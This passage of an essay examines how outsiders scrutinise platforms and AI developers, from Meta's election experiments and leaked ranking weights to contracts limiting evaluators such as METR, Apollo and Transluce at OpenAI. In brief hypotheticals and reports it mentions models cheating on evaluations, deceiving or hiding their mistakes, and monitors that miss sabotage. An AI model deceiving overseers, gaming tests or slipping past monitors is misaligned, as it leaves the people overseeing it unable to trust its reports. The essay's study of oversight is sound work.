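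Meta replied that it had announced its election measures publicly at the time. Guess and colleagues responded that they had warned readers that a different algorithm or period might have produced different results. Both points are fair, but neither resolves the problem. A general warning doesn't tell readers that the algorithm changed during the study, or in which direction. The criticism matters less for the finding on polarisation, since the two groups still saw very different feeds. But it means that the study compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that was under emergency measures for part of the study, and nobody has compared a chronological feed with the ordinary algorithm.

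Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison followed the project for years as its independent observer and published his assessment alongside the first papers. He considered the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend the project as a model, calling it "independence by permission". Meta's staff knew how the data and systems worked, and the academics depended on them to learn what they could ask for. Wagner found no sign that Meta had corrupted the results, but he objected that the next team would need Meta's consent again.

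A dated list of every change to the ranking during the experiment would have let readers judge the emergency measures for themselves. Meta could have supplied one without revealing anything about its users.

### Testing the reasons for secrecy

Platforms most often justify keeping ranking secret by saying that spammers would exploit the details. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published an analysis of Twitter's 2023 release that treated this as a real risk, and X's experience since August supports that view. Mick's thread is essentially a guide to getting more views, with advice on how quickly to reply to strangers and when to post. In November X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, which suggests that it saw enough of this behaviour to want to discourage it.

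But secrecy had not stopped marketers from running their own experiments on feeds long before X published any weights. Some details also help manipulators much more than others. Knowing that a reply counts ten times as much as a like encourages people to ask for replies, which is annoying, but X can respond by discounting those replies. A spammer who knew exactly how many identical messages trigger a spam label could stop one short. X withheld the weights for security reasons in January but published them in August, which suggests that the danger from publishing them is tolerable.

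Competition is a better reason for protecting trained models than for protecting the weights that a ranking formula gives to user actions. A rival with a copy of TikTok's model would save years of work, and China thought such technology valuable enough to place under export control in 2020. X's rivals may copy its code freely under an open licence, but they would gain little from knowing that X gives a copied link a weight of 20, because that number suits X's own users and model. Weights can still reveal a company's plans, for example if the company suddenly starts rewarding longer videos.

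The privacy argument applies to the logs and to models trained on them, which may retain traces of individual users, but not to a list of sixty weights, which contains no information about any person. Each of the three reasons covers a different part of the system, though companies sometimes present them together as a case for withholding everything.

| What a platform could open | What vetted researchers could learn | Main cost |
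|---|---|---|
| Weights, with the date of every change | What the company chose to reward, and when | Easier manipulation, which a delay of a few months would reduce |
| Predictions and scores for a sample of feeds | Why one post ranked above another | A secure environment and checks for privacy |
| Queries to the trained model | Whether it treats similar posts or users differently | Computing power and protection against copying |
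| Experiments on live feeds | What a change does to people | Engineers' time, users' consent and possibly lost revenue |
| Exact spam thresholds | Whether filters remove legitimate posts | A high risk of evasion if they leak |

The second row probably offers the most for the effort it requires. If 1,000 volunteers each saw 100 posts a day and the platform saved sixty predictions for each post, it would store six million numbers a day. At four bytes each, they would take up 24 megabytes, about as much as a few photographs. Including candidate posts that the volunteers never saw would take far more space, perhaps several gigabytes a day, but a large platform could easily store that too. Staff would still have to build and document the system and run the clean room.

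Researchers with these records could recalculate each feed with different weights to see, for instance, whether halving the weight on replies would have moved hostile posts down. This would have answered much of the question that Gauthier and colleagues had to leave open. The calculation would show only the immediate effect. Researchers would need a live experiment to measure how users react to the new feed and how authors adapt to it.

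In the Christchurch Call trial, Dailymotion let outsiders query how strongly its algorithm recommended each video. Vetted researchers can also request such data under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. For spam thresholds, a better approach is an auditor who works inside the company and reports only whether the filters are fair.

Live experiments burden a platform the most, since the chronological feed made people spend less time on Facebook and Instagram. Companies have also argued that major changes to their feeds would break their products. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, doubt this, noting that Meta agreed to new features and settings for teenagers when it faced nearly all the state attorneys general. They introduce MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that lets people see how it ranks posts and change the ranking.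 MySky shows that an open ranking system can work, though Bluesky is much smaller than Facebook and attracts fewer people with a reason to manipulate the ranking.

### What leaks and lawsuits have revealed

Some of the best evidence about ranking has come from leaked company documents. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave journalists and American officials thousands of internal pages. Using these pages, the Washington Post reported that in 2017 Facebook began weighting emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times as heavily as likes. Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic language.

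Facebook reduced the angry face's weight to zero in September 2020. According to the documents, users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on the site didn't fall. This is direct evidence of a single weight's effect, from people who could change it and observe the result. The election experiments began the same month, so the academics were studying a milder algorithm than the one Facebook had used for the previous three years.

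TikTok's internal documents confirmed that it used the same kind of formula. The formula, which The New York Times described in December 2021, multiplied predictions of likes, comments, plays and viewing time by a value for each and added the results.

In January 2023 Forbes reported a practice called "heating", in which TikTok's staff pushed chosen videos into people's feeds by hand. According to an internal document, heated videos accounted for 1% to 2% of daily views. A researcher with a perfect copy of the ranking formula would have missed this, because the staff were overriding the formula.

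Lawsuits have produced similar material. In October 2024 Kentucky Public Radio and NPR published passages that the state of Kentucky had tried to black out in its complaint against TikTok. According to the passages, when TikTok tested a tool that prompts teenagers to stop after an hour, average daily use fell from 108.5 minutes to 107. The complaint also said TikTok had changed its algorithm to show fewer people it considered unattractive. TikTok said the complaint took outdated documents out of context. Plaintiffs choose the most damaging passages, so the documents are better evidence that something happened than of how typical it was.

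Court filings made public in November 2025, in a lawsuit by American school districts against Meta and other platforms, described a 2020 Meta study called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the results and says the method was flawed. Participants knew they had given up Facebook, so their expectations may have affected their answers. In 2025, academics from the election project published a related finding that people who deactivated Facebook for six weeks felt slightly better. Research access therefore produced a similar result, but only the lawsuit revealed that Meta already had one.

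Courts can also make engineers explain a system under oath. During the US government's antitrust case against Google in 2023, Pandu Nayak, a senior search executive, testified about Navboost, a system that uses 13 months of users' clicks to help rank search results. Website owners had argued for years about whether clicks affected ranking, and Google had often played down their role in public statements.

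A court collects this evidence to decide a case, and much of it stays under seal. The public could read the Kentucky passages only because someone had blacked them out badly. After the radio station published them, a judge sealed the whole complaint.

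## Who controls the findings

A researcher who works inside a company or tests its model before release usually signs a contract that covers what she may publish as well as what she may see. If she finds that the company's monitoring failed for half of its training runs, the public learns this only if the contract lets her report it.

### Confidentiality and approval

Most of these contracts begin with a confidentiality agreement, since companies would otherwise share little beyond what customers can already see. METR's agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol also gave OpenAI the right to approve the published text.

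In a footnote to its report, METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the reviewers giving this approval would look for confidential material and not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

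An informal understanding can work well while both sides want the relationship to continue. It offers the least protection when an evaluator finds something that could delay a release or alarm investors, which is when the public most needs to hear about it. If OpenAI never meant to block conclusions, it would have given up little by committing to that in the contract.

METR can freely publish anything that depends only on information that is now public, so OpenAI's disclosures affect how much METR can say. For example, METR can discuss a test score once OpenAI publishes it, but a score that OpenAI keeps private remains subject to the agreement.

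### What a company may remove

Under OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with Transluce and Apollo Research, the evaluator writes the report and OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI's internal tests, but OpenAI sees the text first and can ask for the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information". That phrase covers almost everything an embedded evaluator learns, so how much readers see depends on how often OpenAI requests redactions.

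Apollo negotiated a narrower clause. In the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Suppose Apollo concludes that OpenAI's monitors would miss certain kinds of sabotage, and OpenAI has the description of them removed because it would help an attacker. The redaction would be reasonable, but readers would have to take the conclusion on trust. Apollo's terms do allow it to explain to readers how redactions affect its conclusions.

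The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is harder to justify, because it covers even a bare failure rate that would reveal nothing about a model's design. At least one of the few models Transluce will examine is internal-only. If OpenAI's tests caught deception in the released models but missed it in that one, the public report could include only the good results. Transluce could warn readers that the restriction had affected its conclusions, but couldn't say what it had found.

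Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside OpenAI's management will see them. OpenAI may have commercial reasons to keep outsiders from describing a model it hasn't announced. Those reasons weaken with time, and a ban on such descriptions that expired after a year would protect most of what OpenAI needs to.

### What employees say

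Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for a week because it was slowing down training. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. If its access didn't cover that week's records, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how this limited the conclusions.

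The rule has some advantages, because employees can misremember or repeat rumours, and an attestation, unlike an anonymous remark, puts the company on record. But a refusal is hard to interpret, because OpenAI might decline to confirm a story that is false, confidential or merely embarrassing. The rule also makes narrow access more limiting, since an evaluator who sees fewer records can prove less without the company's help.

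### Time to fix problems

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants outside assessors to delay publishing their findings until it has had time to fix the problems. Security researchers commonly accept such delays, because publishing an unfixed flaw can help attackers. Many fixes are quick, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have taken only about a day to fix some flaws that outside testers reported.

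A delay is harder to justify when there is no quick fix and little for an attacker to exploit. If an evaluator discovers that training has rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, the company may need months to train a better one, and people will keep relying on the old one in the meantime. New models also come out so often that a report delayed by 90 days might describe one the company has already replaced. The contract should set a fixed period that starts when the evaluator reports the problem, because a period that lasts until the company says it has finished could go on indefinitely.

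### Staff, payment and later jobs

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team before the pilot. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems, which is reasonable because they will work on its premises with unreleased models. But a company could also use this power to keep out its sharpest critics, and outsiders might never know. OpenAI could reduce suspicion of this by publishing how many people it rejected and the general reasons.

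Evaluators disagree about payment. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation and says Apollo generally asks for market rates. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result, and it won't take other grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Apollo staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on that company's evaluation.

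Unpaid work looks more independent, but someone else has to fund it, and donors may not want to keep paying for assessments of some of the world's richest companies. Fees from the companies could support a much larger field, but an evaluator whose fee doesn't depend on its findings may still want the company to hire it again. Unpaid evaluators have a similar problem. For example, Transluce needs OpenAI's agreement for its planned follow-up assessment.

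OpenAI also has rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which make people wait before they move between an evaluator and a company. Such moves are common. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by former OpenAI employees Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions two. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo, and Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before she returned to OpenAI. Neither move is evidence of bias, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a company next year has a reason not to annoy it. A long waiting period would weaken that incentive, but it could discourage good researchers from becoming evaluators.

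### Where disagreements go

Transluce can take a dispute past OpenAI's executives to the Safety and Security Committee. It can also raise a concern with the committee directly, which is useful if the executives are part of the problem. But the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, so it isn't an outside arbitrator, and Transluce's published terms set no deadline for an answer. A dispute that took three weeks to settle would use up half of a six-week pilot.

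| | METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo's pilot | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's power over the text | Approval before publication | Can request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limits | OpenAI could block conclusions that depend on non-public information | Employees' statements need attestation or independent proof | No results on internal-only models |
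| What readers learn about the limits | METR describes the terms in its report | Effects of redactions, refused attestations, and questions Apollo couldn't assess | What Transluce requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |
| Payment | None; METR takes no funding from leading AI developers | Apollo generally charges market rates | None, but OpenAI covers computing and workspace |

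### Common standards

Evaluators and companies have started to propose common terms so that they don't have to write each contract from scratch. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare assessments and see, for example, whether one company redacts more than another.

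Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a company's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Stating the claim in advance makes it easier to tell when the evidence falls short. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions about developing AI.

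OpenAI had published its own seven principles for assessors eight days earlier, on 22 September, including the one about time for fixes. It also named four areas for testing. OpenAI and the evaluators agree that assessors should explain their methods. They disagree more over who decides how much evidence is enough. Under Apollo's approach, the amount depends on the claim being assessed, because an evaluator can't verify a statement about all internal use by looking at one model. In practice, OpenAI decides because it grants the access.

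This disagreement became public in December, when Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called the complaint a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). The AI safety group Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had promised in its announcement.

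The announcement could be read either way. OpenAI had promised "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data for the first stage. One part of one model's training could count as a selection, but a reader of the pilot's four broad claims would reasonably have expected more. A better agreement would have listed the models and training runs, or let the evaluator decide what was relevant.

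Apollo had accepted terms for the pilot that it said did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, EconoTimes reported. An evaluator in this position can refuse and learn nothing, or accept and tell readers about the limits. Accepting is probably better for a first pilot, but if evaluators always accept, the company has little reason to improve its terms.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

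Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, so formal terms are only part of what controls the findings. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The newspaper's sources said they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

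Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and he wrote that talking to METR was his job. He says OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR.

OpenAI has given a different account. It told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed violations of its policies on sensitive information (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct by all three and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October, it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

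The other two researchers describe different circumstances. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it hadn't. In the letter, she says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI models. He says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that he coordinated with board members and senior executives. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. All three deny leaking information to the press about OpenAI's Astra model.

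Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI has not published the specific violations and the former employees have an interest in defending their conduct. But both sides could be partly right about Korbak. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation. An employee might have followed the usual practice with outside partners and still broken a rule as OpenAI later interpreted it.

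A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and without that power it would be less willing to invite evaluators in. But employees also need to know in advance what they may say. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such a rule, if written down, could protect employees as a safe harbour protects outside researchers.

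The letter is the main evidence for this fear, and it was written by people who had already left the company. Still, the incentive they describe is plausible. An engineer who notices a gap in the monitoring gains little by telling an evaluator, and she may now think she could lose her job for it. Evaluators would have trouble detecting her silence, because in an interview a frightened employee can seem much like one with nothing to report.

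Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so it has not ended that work. Apollo's December complaint about narrower access fits the second fear, but no public evidence connects the narrower access to the dismissals.

### Testing one sentence

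The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up a common objection to relying on evaluators' access. Access gives an evaluator the chance to find a problem, but to judge whether she would have found it and told the public, readers also need to know what she asked for, what the company refused and what it removed from her report.

METR's conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research depends partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. METR writes in its report that these scores, along with the long-term trend in AI capabilities, lead it to believe that the model's abilities in software and research "are not significantly beyond the state-of-the-art", and it bases its conclusion on this judgement.

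The trend supports the sentence only weakly. It predicts how capable a typical new model will be, so METR could have cited it for almost any model, including an unusually capable one. METR's own measurement couldn't settle the question either, because it depended heavily on how METR counted the model's cheating. The scores are therefore the most important evidence, and they came from the company whose model METR was evaluating.

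METR lists what OpenAI provided, but not what it requested or whether OpenAI refused anything. It also doesn't name the benchmarks or give the scores. If OpenAI had run 20 benchmarks and shared only eight, METR's sentence would read the same as if OpenAI had shared all 20. Readers know more about what the company removed. METR says it made no changes that it considered problematic, but OpenAI could still have taken out details if METR thought the cuts were harmless.

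The sentence may well be true. METR has tested many models, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to advertise high scores. But OpenAI also had a reason to prefer lower ones, because its safety framework applies its strictest rules to models that reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. In the same passage, METR concludes that the model falls short of that level. Given both incentives, readers can't easily guess whether a selection of scores would overstate or understate the model's abilities.

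The sentence would have been much stronger if METR had named the benchmarks, given the scores, and said whether OpenAI had shared every result and whether METR could rerun any of the tests. If some of these details were confidential, METR could have said which ones it was leaving out. Transluce has promised to publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals, which would fill part of this gap.

### Does dependence on a company bias evaluators?

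Clear terms can't stop an evaluator from worrying that it will lose access after a critical report. *why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of people at evaluation organisations who fear losing access to models if they speak out. One commenter found this a better criticism than pointing to friendships between evaluators and company staff, because experts in a small field are bound to know each other. The example is an anecdote, though, and doesn't show that anyone changed a report.

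Some evaluators have criticised companies they depend on. METR criticised Anthropic in its October review, and Apollo criticised OpenAI midway through its own pilot. Dependence therefore doesn't always silence evaluators, but it's impossible to tell from these cases how often evaluators have kept quiet. Chen's reply to Apollo suggests that speaking out can strain relations with a company. While the two sides were still discussing access, he said OpenAI was disappointed at "this attempt to influence decision making".

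Better evidence comes from other industries. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative in an experiment with 473 factories, published in 2013. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team recheck some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

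The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't separate the effect of payment from that of the rechecks. Pollution is also much easier to measure again than a model's tendency to deceive, and AI evaluators may have more to lose from a false report because their work depends on a public reputation. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that auditors can mislead the public when the companies they audit choose and pay them.

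Companies can also end up with mostly lenient evaluators even if no evaluator ever softens a report. Suppose half of evaluators are strict and write critical reports 70% of the time, while the other half are lenient and do so 30% of the time. If companies drop half of the evaluators who criticise them in each round, about 69% of those left after three rounds will be lenient, and the share of critical reports will have fallen from 50% to 42%.

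The numbers are invented, but they show why an honest evaluator doesn't solve the problem that the observer of Meta's election experiments called "independence by permission". To solve it, someone other than the company would have to choose the evaluator, or at least make it hard for the company to drop one after a critical report. Illinois's annual audits won't do this, because developers will still hire their own auditors. A central fund could assign evaluators to companies, as in Gujarat, and pay a second team to recheck a random sample of the first team's transcripts.
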